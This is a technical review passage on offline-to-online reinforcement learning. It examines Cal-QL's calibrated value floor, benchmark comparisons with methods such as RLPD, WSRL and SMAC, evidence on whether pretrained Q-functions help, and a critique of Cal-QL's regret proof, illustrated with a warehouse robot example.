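| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.544 | 0.598 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | −3.150 | 0.598 |
| Average for the learned policy | | | −2.401 | 0.602 |

No delivery can earn less than zero, so CQL's negative estimate for its policy is below the value of any possible policy. Almost any result would look good by comparison. Cal-QL's estimate is just above the old controller's average.

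One drawback of the floor is that the Q-value at station B is now higher than the average reward. The weight α also has to be large enough. At 0.01, the estimate for the learned policy is 0.595, just below the floor, because the upward push on B is too weak. Nakamoto and colleagues say that a large α guarantees the floor when Q-values are stored in a table. With neural networks there is no such guarantee, though in their experiments the floor held on average over the states in the data.

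In most of their experiments, Nakamoto and colleagues calculate V_ref(s) by adding up the rewards from state s to the end of the recorded episode. If the old controller needed another 30 seconds to deliver a crate from a certain spot, the floor there is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. This method requires no extra training and changes only one line of code.

Such a floor can be very noisy, though, because the estimate may come from the return of a single episode, as *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026) points out. Suppose the old controller succeeds half the time from some state, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The state's true value under that controller is 0.5, but the recorded return is either 0 or 1. After a failure the floor gives no protection, and after a success it is twice as high as it should be. A neural network smooths this out to some extent, because it outputs similar values for similar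 states.

Nakamoto and colleagues tested a smoother alternative on the simulated kitchen tasks. They trained a second network to predict the recorded returns and used its predictions as the floor, and performance stayed largely the same. They conclude that errors in the reference value don't matter much. That conclusion may be too strong for one group of tasks, particularly as the second network learned from the same returns. The test doesn't show what happens when the logs contain too few complete episodes or the returns are wrong for other reasons.

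Once the agent goes online, it trains on a mixture of old and new data. Old data made up a quarter of each batch in the kitchen tasks and half in most of the others. A larger share of old data generally slowed improvement on a task in which a robot hand opens a door. But old data also seem to steady the agent, since Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, found that Cal-QL's performance drops when it switches to online training without them. The conservative term can also stay online. For the pick-and-place task, Nakamoto and colleagues kept it but cut α from 5 to 0.5.

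### Results on eleven tasks

Nakamoto and colleagues compared Cal-QL with nine other methods on eleven tasks. In four of them, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, and in three, a robot arm does a series of jobs in a kitchen. Three more use a robot hand that turns a pen, opens a door or moves a ball, and the last is the pick-and-place task. Most results are averages over six runs.

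Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 is the highest possible return. Regret is the agent's average shortfall from this maximum during online learning, scaled so that 0 means a perfect score throughout and 1 means complete failure throughout. The table shows the average for each group of tasks.

| Tasks | CQL score, before → after | Cal-QL score, before → after | CQL regret | Cal-QL regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
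| Mazes (4) | 47 → 90 | 47 → 95 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Kitchen (3) | 47 → 53 | 42 → 76 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Robot hand (3) | 28 → 57 | 39 → 96 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Pick-and-place (1) | 50 → 97 | 49 → 99 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| All eleven | 42 → 71 | 44 → 90 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL and CQL started from almost the same average score, but Cal-QL improved far more. Cal-QL's regret of 0.22 means its average score over the whole of online learning was about 78. IQL started higher than both, at 50, and finished at 69 with a regret of 0.38.

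Most of the difference between Cal-QL and CQL comes from the kitchen and robot-hand tasks. On the pen task, CQL fell from 55 to 13 and never recovered, while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. The two methods performed about equally in the two medium-sized mazes. On the pick-and-place task, which had led Nakamoto and colleagues to the diagnosis, Cal-QL improved regret only slightly. CQL recovered there in time to bring its average up, so its large drop contributed very little to the overall difference between the methods.

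The drop is easier to see in learning curves from the start of online learning. CQL's performance fell in all the kitchen, robot-hand and pick-and-place tasks, while Cal-QL's fell much less and soon recovered. This is the best evidence that scale matters, because the two methods differ only in the floor, but it also shows that the floor doesn't remove the drop entirely.

Dropping the conservative term at the switch to online learning didn't work. Nakamoto and colleagues also pretrained agents with CQL and then continued with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online method without that term, on the same mixture of old and new data. The average score fell from 42 to 29. On the three kitchen tasks, it fell from 71, 59 and 21 to between 0 and 6. SAC without pretraining averaged 23 with the offline data and 4 without it.

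Cal-QL's results are less favourable on a separate set of simulated robots that run, hop or walk. Over 15 datasets, average regret was 0.17 for Cal-QL and 0.12 for CQL. CQL also had the higher final score, 0.96 against 0.90, on a scale where 1 is roughly expert level. CQL had lower regret on all but two of the datasets, both of which came from random policies. Nakamoto and colleagues call the two methods comparable here, but these results favour CQL.

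The floor may be one reason. The recordings in these datasets don't end in a terminal state, so the researchers had no complete returns to use and had to estimate the reference values with a neural network. They don't test whether this caused the difference. Cal-QL still had lower regret than IQL (0.42) and AWAC (0.26).

### Narrow and broad data

To find out when the floor helps, Nakamoto and colleagues changed the data but kept the same robot and type of maze. They made a narrow dataset by writing a controller that always walked the four-legged robot from one starting point to one goal. They also used a broad dataset with many starting points and goals.

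With the narrow data, CQL's Q-values were far too low. As they rose at the start of online learning, the agent's performance fell and never recovered. Cal-QL's performance did not drop when online learning began. With the broad data, the two methods behaved almost identically, and neither needed time to correct its Q-values.

The researchers also tracked the share of transitions in the data for which the floor was active. With the broad data, this share was almost always close to zero, because CQL's Q-values were already above the reference policy's value. In that case, Cal-QL works just like CQL. With the narrow data, the floor was active for many more transitions.

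Narrow data leave most actions untested, so CQL lowers the value estimates for a large share of the actions the policy might take, and errors in the neural network can lower the estimates for good actions too. Broad data often come from a mixture of good and bad behaviour, which lowers the reference policy's value, so the estimates stay above the floor more easily. This agrees with the table, since the robot-hand datasets are narrow, with about 25 human demonstrations per task plus episodes from a policy trained to imitate them. *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* also found a worse collapse with less diverse data, although the problem there was that value estimates were too high.

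The walking and hopping robots fit this pattern less well. Data from an expert policy should be narrow, yet CQL had lower regret than Cal-QL on all three expert datasets. So narrow data don't guarantee that the floor will help.

### Other data and other tasks

The choice of data matters in other ways too. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* ran the original Cal-QL code on data collected by its own agents instead of the standard datasets. It tested twelve tasks, each with data collected in two ways. Fine-tuning raised the average score in 12 of the 24 cases and lowered it in the other 12.

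Some of the largest drops in score were on the kitchen tasks, where Cal-QL had done well in the original experiments. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is SAC after 1.5 million steps, the score on one kitchen task fell from 115 to 41 with one dataset and from 142 to 25 with the other. The score on another kitchen task fell from 589 to 56 with the second dataset. Scores varied widely across the ten runs, but drops this large are hard to explain by chance.

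This test was harder than the original. For the first of these tasks, the agents had 400,000 to 450,000 steps of fine-tuning instead of 1.25 million, and their data contained far fewer successes than the human demonstrations in the standard dataset. The agent also earned a reward of 1 only at the moment it completed a job, while in the original set-up its reward at every step was the number of jobs completed so far.

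With the original type of reward, the first fall was 42% instead of 64%, and the second became a rise of about 10%. Both rewards favour the same jobs, so the improvement probably came from more frequent feedback, which a lower bound on the Q-values can't provide.

In all of these experiments, the agent kept learning the task it had already trained on, which Nakamoto and colleagues name as a limitation of their work. If the warehouse moves its packing station, the recorded returns no longer give the old controller's value. If the new trips are longer, the floor will be too high, and the robot's initial value estimate for its usual route may exceed the return that any route can now deliver.

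## Do pretrained Q-functions still help in recent experiments?

An agent trained with Cal-QL starts online fine-tuning with a pretrained Q-function, a pretrained policy and the offline data. Nakamoto and colleagues kept all three in their main experiments, so their results can't show which of them the agent needs. Researchers have tried giving the agent only the data, a policy without a Q-function, or a policy and a Q-function without the data. Several found that the agent learned just as well, or better, without the pretrained Q-function.

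### Old data without a pretrained agent

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) skipped pretraining in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. Their method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), starts with a random policy and random Q-values. It runs SAC, the online method that did badly in Nakamoto and colleagues' tests, with a few changes. Half of every training batch comes from the old data and half from the agent's own experience. The agent trains ten Q-functions and can update them several times for every step it takes. It also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a fixed overall size.

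Layer normalisation puts a limit on the Q-values. Let ψ(s, a) be the rescaled output of the network's last hidden layer, with a length of at most 1, and let w be the weights that turn this output into a Q-value. Then

|Q(s, a)| = |w · relu(ψ(s, a))| ≤ ‖w‖

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. However strange the action, its Q-value can't exceed the length of w. RLPD doesn't push the values of unfamiliar actions down as CQL does. It only stops them from growing without limit, and leaves the agent to find out by trial whether they are too high. When Ball and colleagues cut the data for the robot-hand tasks to 22 human demonstrations, RLPD still beat earlier methods. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of the tasks.

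On 21 simulated tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier results for each group of tasks. It scored 2.5 times the previous best on the door-opening task and solved the mazes in less than a third of the usual number of steps. The pretrained agents started far ahead, but RLPD caught up after roughly 10,000 online steps.

Those steps are quick to run in a simulator, but at one action per second they would take the warehouse robot almost three hours, and it would begin by driving around at random. RLPD has no early drop because it starts without a pretrained policy, but at first it would perform much worse than the old controller. Its results show that old data can make learning fast without any pretraining, but they are of little use to an operator who already has a working policy and wants to keep it working.

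### Dropping the data after a warm-up

Zhou and colleagues did the reverse with WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning), which keeps the pretrained policy and Q-function but discards the data. They dropped the data partly because training on a huge dataset throughout online learning is slow. Another reason was that Cal-QL, which kept its old data, learned more slowly than RLPD in three environments despite its head start.

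Simply removing the data severely hurt existing methods. On one of the kitchen tasks, the success rates of agents trained with CQL and IQL fell to near zero and never recovered. The Cal-QL agent recovered but barely improved on its starting level.

Zhou and colleagues explain this as a "downward spiral" in the Q-values. Suppose the robot turns a little wide on its way to the junction and reaches a spot that isn't in the logs. The true value there is about 0.80, but conservative training has pushed the estimate down to 0.20. The next update moves the value of the previous step towards −0.01 + 0.20 = 0.19, and the step before that then moves towards 0.18. The low estimate therefore spreads to states the robot used to value correctly. Old data would counteract this, because they contain many ordinary trips through the junction. Cal-QL's floor offers limited protection because it applies to states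 in the data, and the underestimates start outside them.

WSRL replaces the offline data with a few new rollouts. For the first 5,000 steps, the agent acts with the frozen pretrained policy and stores the results in a replay buffer. These rollouts mostly stay close to the offline data, where the Q-values are less pessimistic. The agent then starts learning with a version of SAC much like RLPD's, with ten Q-functions, layer normalisation and four updates per step. Filling the buffer with data from random actions instead hardly helped, so the warm-up does more than supply extra data. Adding the whole offline dataset gave no further advantage on average.

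In most comparisons, WSRL learned at least as fast as methods that kept their offline data, including RLPD. Zhou and colleagues also tested it on a real robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into a frame. The policy pretrained with Cal-QL succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, WSRL succeeded in all 20. SERL, a version of RLPD for real robots, succeeded in none after 50 minutes. On this one task, a pretrained start clearly beat data alone. The researchers also confined the arm to a fixed region, a safeguard that did not depend on the Q-values.

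The warm-up doesn't prevent the early drop. When Zhou and colleagues tested WSRL every 2,000 steps, its performance dropped soon after the warm-up ended, then recovered faster than CQL or Cal-QL did without old data. They also tried freezing the policy for another 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the Q-function kept learning, but performance still dropped once they unfroze the policy. They argue that no method without old data can avoid a drop on every task, because when the reward is binary, a tiny change in an action can turn success into failure.

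WSRL also depends on starting from a decent pretrained agent. On a task where a robot hand has to move a ball, the agent's success rate was near zero after pretraining with Cal-QL, and WSRL then learned nothing.

### The same policy with and without a Q-function

WSRL starts from a pretrained policy and a pretrained Q-function, so Zhou and colleagues tested what each contributes. Without the pretrained policy, learning in the kitchen tasks was much slower. Without the pretrained Q-function, learning was slower in the mazes but about the same in the kitchen and robot-hand tasks. They suggest that the maze data produce a better Q-function because they cover far more states and actions.

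In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) mainly compared pretrained Q-functions with randomly initialised ones. They used six simulated robot-arm tasks: lifting a block, moving a can, fitting a tool onto a square peg, arranging cubes, handling several objects in a scene, and solving a puzzle with buttons. For each task, they trained a policy to imitate between 10 and 100 demonstrations. They then trained two agents online from this same policy, one with a Q-function pretrained on the same data and the other with a random Q-function.

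In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained Q-function brought little or no benefit, and on several tasks it made learning worse. Where it sped up early learning, the agent without it soon caught up. The results were similar when they raised the number of updates per step from 1 to 20, and when they replaced their online algorithm with RLPD. Each result averages only three runs, so small differences are unreliable, but a large benefit would probably have shown up.

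In other experiments, reported in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a random Q-function ruined a good pretrained policy, because the policy was updated using meaningless value estimates. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that a Q-function learned from scratch often disrupts the policy early on, and trains the new Q-function before fine-tuning starts.

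The online algorithm probably explains much of this disagreement. Dong and colleagues mainly used EXPO, in which the Q-function can't change the imitation policy. The agent samples eight actions from this policy, a smaller network edits each by at most 0.1, and the agent takes whichever of the sixteen original and edited actions has the highest Q-value. Even if the Q-values are random, the agent chooses among actions close to what the imitation policy would do, so a random Q-function may be harmless in EXPO. In plain SAC, nothing limits how far the Q-function can move the policy. The check with RLPD suggests that this explanation is incomplete, but RLPD also trains on the demonstrations throughout.

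Xiao and colleagues propose a longer period of data collection before the policy changes. During this period, the agent acts with the frozen policy, mixed with occasional random actions, and trains a new Q-function on the results. The method needs neither old data nor an old Q-function, and its final results were competitive with methods that use them. When the starting policy was weak, performance still dropped at first. Adding a term that made the policy imitate its stored experience removed the drop but could limit later improvement. The random actions are also a problem outside a simulator. For example, people would have to clear the aisles before the warehouse robot could choose one action in ten at random.

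Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, train the new Q-function on the old data instead, for 10,000 updates, or about 30 seconds on their hardware. They train the policy by imitation alone. They added this procedure to four existing algorithms and tested them on 25 simulated tasks in five groups, plus three tasks with human demonstrations. On the simulated tasks, the new Q-function matched or beat one trained throughout the offline stage. On a group of button puzzles, one algorithm's success rate rose from below 0.4 to about 0.7. The procedure gave no consistent gain on the tasks with human demonstrations.

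Most of these comparisons change both the Q-function and the policy, because the usual procedure also lets the Q-function shape the policy during offline training. The algorithm QC is an exception because it trains its policy by imitation in either case and uses the Q-function only to choose among the policy's suggestions. Starting with a new Q-function still helped QC on two of the five groups, though by less, and did no worse on the others. This is fairly good evidence that long offline training of the Q-function can hurt. It doesn't show that offline training is useless, since the new Q-function also had a short warm-up on the old data, and learning could become unstable without it.

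### The wrong policy's Q-function

Dong and colleagues argue that a Q-function trained on relevant data helps so little because it estimates the value of actions under the starting policy, while the agent needs their value under the much better policy it will eventually follow.

Suppose the robot can leave the storage hall by the north door or the south door. The old controller drives badly on the north side, so under its policy the north door has a value of 0.50 and the south door 0.70. Under the best policy, which drives well everywhere, the values are 0.90 and 0.75. A perfectly accurate Q-function for the old controller therefore ranks the south door higher, even though the north door is better under the best policy. Correcting the scale of the Q-values wouldn't help, because the ranking would stay the same.

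To test the idea, Dong and colleagues trained a starting policy until it succeeded almost every time, then trained its Q-function until it stopped changing. They compared the relative values it gave to different actions with those from the Q-functions of ten agents that had mastered the task online. The relative values differed even in this favourable case, though not by much. Three methods of improving the policy against the Q-function offline before fine-tuning didn't bring these values closer together or speed up fine-tuning.

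The difference is small, so another cause is possible, which Dong and colleagues also describe. A single trained policy tends to repeat nearly the same action in a given state, so a Q-function trained on its data can learn how good the state is but almost nothing about which action to take. The Q-function's values barely varied from one action to another. Such a Q-function would be little help in choosing actions, whichever policy it described.

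To widen the range of actions, Initialization via Policy Ensemble (IPE) trains several extra policies on the same demonstrations, lets each act in the environment, and pools the results as the agent's first experience. The policies differ slightly because of their random starting weights, design or the part of the data they were trained on. On average over the six tasks, fine-tuning performance was 1.26 times that of the agent with the ordinary pretrained Q-function. Performance generally rose with the number of policies, even when the total number of episodes stayed the same, and was best with five extra policies.

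The gain therefore came from more varied experience, which the agent had to act to collect. The extra policies contributed 20 to 200 episodes, depending on the task, and 10% to 30% of those episodes failed. In a warehouse, those failures would have to be weighed against the benefit of a good start.

### A Q-function shaped for the online algorithm

A different kind of pretraining might still produce a useful Q-function. In *SMAC*, De Lara and Shkurti (2026) investigate the early drop by examining the solution that the online algorithm moves towards. They mix an agent's network weights from before and after SAC fine-tuning in different proportions and measure the reward each mixture earns. If the reward falls and then rises again as the mixture shifts from the old weights to the new ones, a low-reward valley separates the two solutions.

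De Lara and Shkurti found valleys for Cal-QL, IQL and TD3-BC on a kitchen task and the door-opening task, and all three methods had an early drop there. On a hopping robot, three of the four methods tested had neither a valley nor a drop. The match is striking, but training doesn't follow a straight line between the two sets of weights, as they acknowledge, so the valleys could be a symptom of whatever causes the drop.

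More data did not remove the drop in performance. In two environments, agents were pretrained on larger and larger datasets from a policy with a 70% success rate, until the data sufficed to learn an optimal policy offline. They still lost much of what they had learned soon after going online. The same happened with a dataset of more than 10 million steps for the door-opening task. Theorists can say what the data must cover for a regret bound to hold, but these tests suggest that coverage alone won't keep performance steady if the online algorithm doesn't suit the pretrained networks.

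Their method, SMAC (Score-Matched Actor-Critic), gives the Q-function a property that SAC's solutions have. SAC rewards an agent for keeping some randomness in its actions, with a weight τ. Under the best policy for this objective, π*,

log π*(a|s) = Q*(s, a)/τ − (a term that doesn't depend on a)

so the slope of Q* with respect to the action is τ times the slope of log π*. The latter slope is called the score, and it points towards more likely actions. De Lara and Shkurti estimate the score of the recorded actions with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and steer it towards actions from successful episodes. They then train the Q-function on

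loss = average squared Bellman error + κ × average of | slope of Q(s, a) − c(s) × score(s, a) |²

where κ is a weight that the designer sets and c(s) is a scaling factor that the agent learns.

Suppose the old controller's speed in a corridor varied around 0.5 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a normal distribution, the score at speed a is −(a − 0.5)/0.01. If c is 0.01, the slope of Q is −(a − 0.5), so the Q-value is 0.02 lower at a speed of 0.7 than at 0.5, and 0.125 lower at 1.0. The estimates decline smoothly as the robot's behaviour moves away from the old controller's. This is a form of pessimism, but the Bellman error, not the score, still determines the overall level of the Q-values.

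De Lara and Shkurti tested SMAC on six tasks, with five runs each and 200,000 online steps. When they fine-tuned with SAC, performance dropped for Cal-QL on three of the four tasks where they could use it, for IQL on four of six, and for TD3-BC on five of six. SMAC's performance did not drop on any task. SMAC also transferred smoothly to TD3, another standard online algorithm, on all six tasks.

They also measured regret, defined as the average shortfall from the highest reward that any agent reached on the task. The table compares SMAC's lowest regret across four online algorithms with the lowest that any other offline method reached with any of the four. The units differ between tasks.

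| Task | SMAC | Best other method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 50.3 | 120.0 | −58% |
| Kitchen | 131.4 | 256.6 | −49% |
| Moving a ball | 58.3 | 95.2 | −39% |
| Turning a pen | 5.3 | 8.0 | −34% |
| Hopping robot | 297.3 | 293.7 | +1% |
| Walking robot | 544.4 | 454.9 | +20% |

SMAC seems to need both score matching and Muon, a newer method for adjusting a network's weights that it uses during offline training. With the more common Adam, performance dropped on three of the six tasks. The other methods' performance still dropped on the kitchen task when they used Muon. SMAC also takes about twice as long to train offline as Cal-QL, but doubling Cal-QL's training on the kitchen task didn't bring it up to SMAC's performance.

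SMAC shows that one pretrained Q-function can be far better than another. De Lara and Shkurti didn't compare their pretrained Q-function with a randomly initialised one attached to the same policy, so their results don't contradict those of Dong and colleagues.

### The case for Cal-QL

The experiments differ in ways that affect what they can say about Cal-QL.

| Study | Starting policy | Starting Q-function | Old data online |
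|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Random | Random | Half of each batch |
| Zhou and colleagues | Offline learning, mostly Cal-QL | From the same training | None |
| Xiao and colleagues | Offline learning or imitation | New, trained online before the policy changes | None |
| Dong and colleagues | Imitation of demonstrations | Random, or trained on the Bellman error alone | Half of each batch |
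| Li and colleagues | Imitation | New, trained briefly on old data | Kept |
| De Lara and Shkurti | Offline learning with score matching | From the same training | Half of each batch |

Dong and colleagues pretrained a Q-function without Cal-QL's conservative term or floor, and they didn't use it to train the policy, so their experiments didn't test Cal-QL. Their demonstrations came from experts, and on three of the six tasks all of them succeeded. Such data contain little information about what to avoid, so a Q-function had less to learn than in Nakamoto and colleagues' mazes, where Zhou and colleagues found that a pretrained Q-function did help.

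Zhou and colleagues started WSRL on three kitchen tasks with Q-functions from CQL, IQL and Cal-QL. All three worked about equally well, with at most a small advantage for Cal-QL, so Cal-QL's floor made little difference after a warm-up. Xiao and colleagues gave a running robot a policy pretrained with Cal-QL and compared Cal-QL's own Q-function with three taken from different stages of a SAC agent's online training. All three SAC Q-functions led to faster learning and a higher final score than Cal-QL's, even the one from when the agent could barely run, though it caused an initial drop. Cal-QL's values for unfamiliar actions were still too low after 500,000 online steps.

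The running robot was a hard case for Cal-QL, which had done worse than CQL on similar robots in Nakamoto and colleagues' tests. The SAC agent's Q-functions also benefited from online experience, which Cal-QL's lacked. But the result suggests that Q-values can remain very pessimistic even when the reference policy's value sets a floor under them.

Cal-QL looks better when it is also used for the online phase. De Lara and Shkurti saw its performance drop sharply on the kitchen task when they switched to SAC. When they continued with Cal-QL and kept the old data, there was no such collapse and no valley, but learning was much slower than with SMAC followed by SAC. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that SAC learned much faster than Cal-QL after the same warm-up. Cal-QL therefore remains a reasonable choice when a steady start matters more than speed, but the evidence that it is the best way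 to reach a high final score is now weak.

Most of these studies focus mainly on speed and final scores. All of them plot performance during learning, but only de Lara and Shkurti report regret, which they measure against the best agent they saw. None reports how often an agent did worse than the policy that produced its data. Nakamoto and colleagues prove a limit on regret for a version of their method, but none of the newer methods has such a proof.

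## What does the regret theorem guarantee?

Nakamoto and colleagues prove their regret theorem for an idealised version of Cal-QL. They start by splitting the agent's shortfall in each episode into two parts:

V(comparator) − V(agent) = [V(comparator) − estimate] + [estimate − V(agent)]

The estimate is the agent's highest Q-value in the starting state, which is the Q-value of the action it is about to take. Nakamoto and colleagues call the left-hand bracket miscalibration and the right-hand bracket overestimation. The three cases below use the warehouse robot, with the main corridor, worth 0.80, as the comparator.

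| What the robot does | Estimate | True value | Miscalibration | Overestimation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the corridor, which it values at 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Switches to the yard, which it values at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Takes a blocked aisle, which it values at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

The top two rows show the earlier example of unlearning. Pessimism limits overestimation but allows miscalibration to grow. A floor of 0.50 under the estimates would keep miscalibration at or below 0.30.

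### The earlier theorem for Hy-Q

Nakamoto and colleagues adapted their proof from *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which proved a regret bound for an algorithm called Hy-Q (hybrid Q-learning). Hy-Q chooses from a fixed list of candidate Q-functions, and each episode has H steps. After every episode, it adds one new transition per step to its data. Then, working backwards from the last step, it picks for each step the candidate that comes closest, on all the old and new data, to the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state. In the next episode, it takes the actions with the highest Q-values. Hy-Q uses neither pessimism nor a floor.

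Suppose the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and 1. Then for any comparator, with high probability,

regret after K episodes ≤ C · H · √( d K log|F| )

up to constants and logarithmic factors. |F| is the number of candidates. Its logarithm grows slowly, from about 7 for a thousand candidates to about 14 for a million.

C is the concentrability coefficient of the comparator. Each candidate has a ratio, which is the sum of its average Bellman errors along the comparator's path divided by the square root of its total mean squared Bellman error on the offline data. C is the largest of these ratios, or 1 if they are all smaller than 1. For example, if an episode is a single decision and the comparator's action makes up one ninth of the data, a candidate that is wrong only about that action has a ratio of 3. No candidate can have a larger ratio, so C is 3.

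The remaining symbol, d, is the bilinear rank. Suppose the agent takes the actions that candidate f rates highest, and we measure the average Bellman error of another candidate, g, along its path. The rank is d if the size of this error always equals the inner product of two lists of d numbers, one that depends only on f and one that depends only on g. With a table of Q-values, d is at most the number of state-action pairs. Roughly, d limits how many times the agent can find an error on its path that it could not have detected from its earlier paths.

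The offline data limit miscalibration. As in the proof for pessimistic value iteration, the comparator's value exceeds the agent's estimate by at most the sum of the Bellman errors along the comparator's path. With K offline transitions for each step, that sum is at most about C√(H log|F| / K) per episode, or C√(HK log|F|) over K episodes.

The agent's overestimation is at most the sum of the Bellman errors along its own path, which the offline data may not cover. If these errors are small, the agent's estimate is about right, and if they are large, the agent has reached unfamiliar states and the next regression will include data from there. Because the rank is d, the total overestimation is at most about H√(dK log|F|).

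Song and colleagues illustrate this with a task of two decisions. Turning left leads to a room where both actions give a reward of 1. Turning right leads to a room where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The data contain only the left room, so two candidates fit them equally well, each assigning the reward in the right room to a different action. Both rate the right turn as highly as the left. An offline agent may therefore turn right, pick the wrong action and get no reward for as long as it runs. Hy-Q would make that mistake once, and the result would rule out the wrong candidate.

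Adding the two totals gives C√(HK log|F|) + H√(dK log|F|), which the theorem rounds up to the single product above.

### What the floor adds

The version of Cal-QL in the proof changes Hy-Q by one line. After each regression, it raises any estimate below the reference policy's true Q-value to that value. For any comparator, with high probability and again up to constants and logarithms, Nakamoto and colleagues state that the regret is at most the smaller of these two expressions:

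coverage bound = C · H · √( d K log|F| )

gap bound = K · [ V(comparator) − V(reference) ] + H · √( d_ref K log|F| )

Here C counts only candidates on or above the floor, so it can't be larger than in Hy-Q's theorem. The appendix defines d_ref as the rank of a smaller class of functions that contains the reference policy's Q-function, and assumes that d_ref is at most d. The main text describes d_ref as the rank of the candidates above the floor.

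Hy-Q has only the coverage bound. If the data include few of the states and actions that the comparator visits, C may be so large that the coverage bound is useless. Cal-QL's gap bound doesn't contain C, so it still limits the regret when the reference policy is almost as good as the comparator. If the reference policy is poor but its data are broad, the coverage bound is smaller, and Cal-QL has much the same guarantee as Hy-Q.

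### A step that doesn't follow

The published proof splits the episodes into two groups. In K₁ episodes, the agent's starting estimate is above the reference policy's Q-value, and the proof bounds miscalibration by the gap between the comparator and the reference policy. For the other K₂ episodes, it uses the coverage argument. The resulting regret bound is a sum of terms from both groups.

At the end, the proof replaces this sum with two cases. If K₁ is much larger than K₂, the regret satisfies the coverage bound, and otherwise it satisfies the gap bound. The last line concludes that the regret is at most the smaller of the two bounds, but that doesn't follow. If the bounds are 3,000 and 1,500, and we know only that one of them holds, we can be sure only that the regret is at most 3,000.

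The proof also seems to swap the two counts. It multiplies the gap by K₂ and the coverage term by K₁, but its own definitions require the opposite. Correcting this pairs the rank d with the gap and d_ref with the coverage term, which is the reverse of what the theorem states.

### A direct argument

A simpler argument, original to this report, avoids the case distinction. It starts with the effect of the floor on the Bellman errors.

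Suppose that all estimates for the next step are at or above the reference policy's true Q-values, Q_ref. The regression target for the current step is the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Then

target ≥ reward + highest Q_ref in the next state ≥ reward + V_ref of the next state = Q_ref now

The target is therefore at or above the floor too. If the regression estimate is below the floor, clipping it to the floor moves it towards the target and never past it. For example, if the floor is 0.50, the target 0.80 and the estimate 0.40, clipping reduces the error from 0.40 to 0.30. Estimates above the floor don't change. The argument starts at the end of the episode, where all values are zero, and works backwards through the steps.

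So clipping never enlarges a Bellman error, whichever path the agent or the comparator takes, and Hy-Q's bounds on both parts of the regret survive. The floor also gives another limit on miscalibration. The agent's estimate is at least the reference policy's value, so miscalibration is at most the gap. This limit and the coverage limit hold in the same episodes, so the smaller one does too. Adding overestimation gives

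regret ≤ min{ C√(HK log|F|), K · gap } + H√(d′ K log|F|)

where d′ is the rank of the clipped candidates. The opening episode is an exception, because the algorithm begins with every estimate at zero, but that costs at most 1. Up to constants, this bound implies the theorem's minimum, with d′ in place of both d and d_ref.

The floor must use true values only for actions that the reference policy might take. For all other actions, it can be the lowest possible total reward. The argument requires only that the next state's highest estimate be at least V_ref wherever the reference policy might go, which is still true with this floor. An operator therefore doesn't need to know what the old controller would have earned after entering the narrow aisle.

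The theorem also requires that the regression can represent the target computed from any clipped candidate function, a property called completeness, and that the clipped functions have bounded rank. Both conditions hold for a table of Q-values. They are less certain when Q-values are linear in fixed features, because the maximum of two linear functions is usually not linear, so the rank bound would need a separate proof. Nobody has established either condition for neural networks.

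### How the bounds grow

The table uses H = 2, log|F| = 5 and a rank of d = 5, so H√(d log|F|) = 10. With C = 3 and a gap of 0.05, the coverage bound is 30√K and the gap bound is 0.05K + 10√K, ignoring constants and other logarithms. The last two columns show the sum from Hy-Q's proof before rounding and the bound from the direct argument.

| Episodes (K) | Coverage bound | Gap bound | Hy-Q's unrounded sum | Direct argument |
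|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 949 | 366 | 616 | 366 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,949 | 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 9,487 | 8,162 | 6,162 | 6,162 |
| 160,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 7,795 | 7,795 |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 19,487 | 19,487 |

The gap bound is the smaller of the theorem's two bounds until K = 160,000. In general, the two bounds cross at K = ((C − 1) × 10 / gap)², so halving the gap makes the floor useful for four times as long. If C is 1, the floor gives no advantage.

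The floor is less useful than it appears from comparing the theorem's two bounds. At 10,000 episodes, the regret bound is 3,000 without the floor and 1,500 with it, but much of the 3,000 comes from rounding. The unrounded sum for Hy-Q is only 1,949, and compared with that sum, the floor stops helping after 36,000 episodes.

The constants in the bound are large. In Song and colleagues' proof, the overestimation term has an extra factor of 16√(2 log(1 + K/d)), which is about 62 at 10,000 episodes. With this factor, that term alone exceeds the number of episodes, K, until K reaches about 600,000. Since an agent can't lose more than 1 per episode, the bound is uninformative until then. The theorem describes how regret scales, but an operator couldn't use it to budget for losses.

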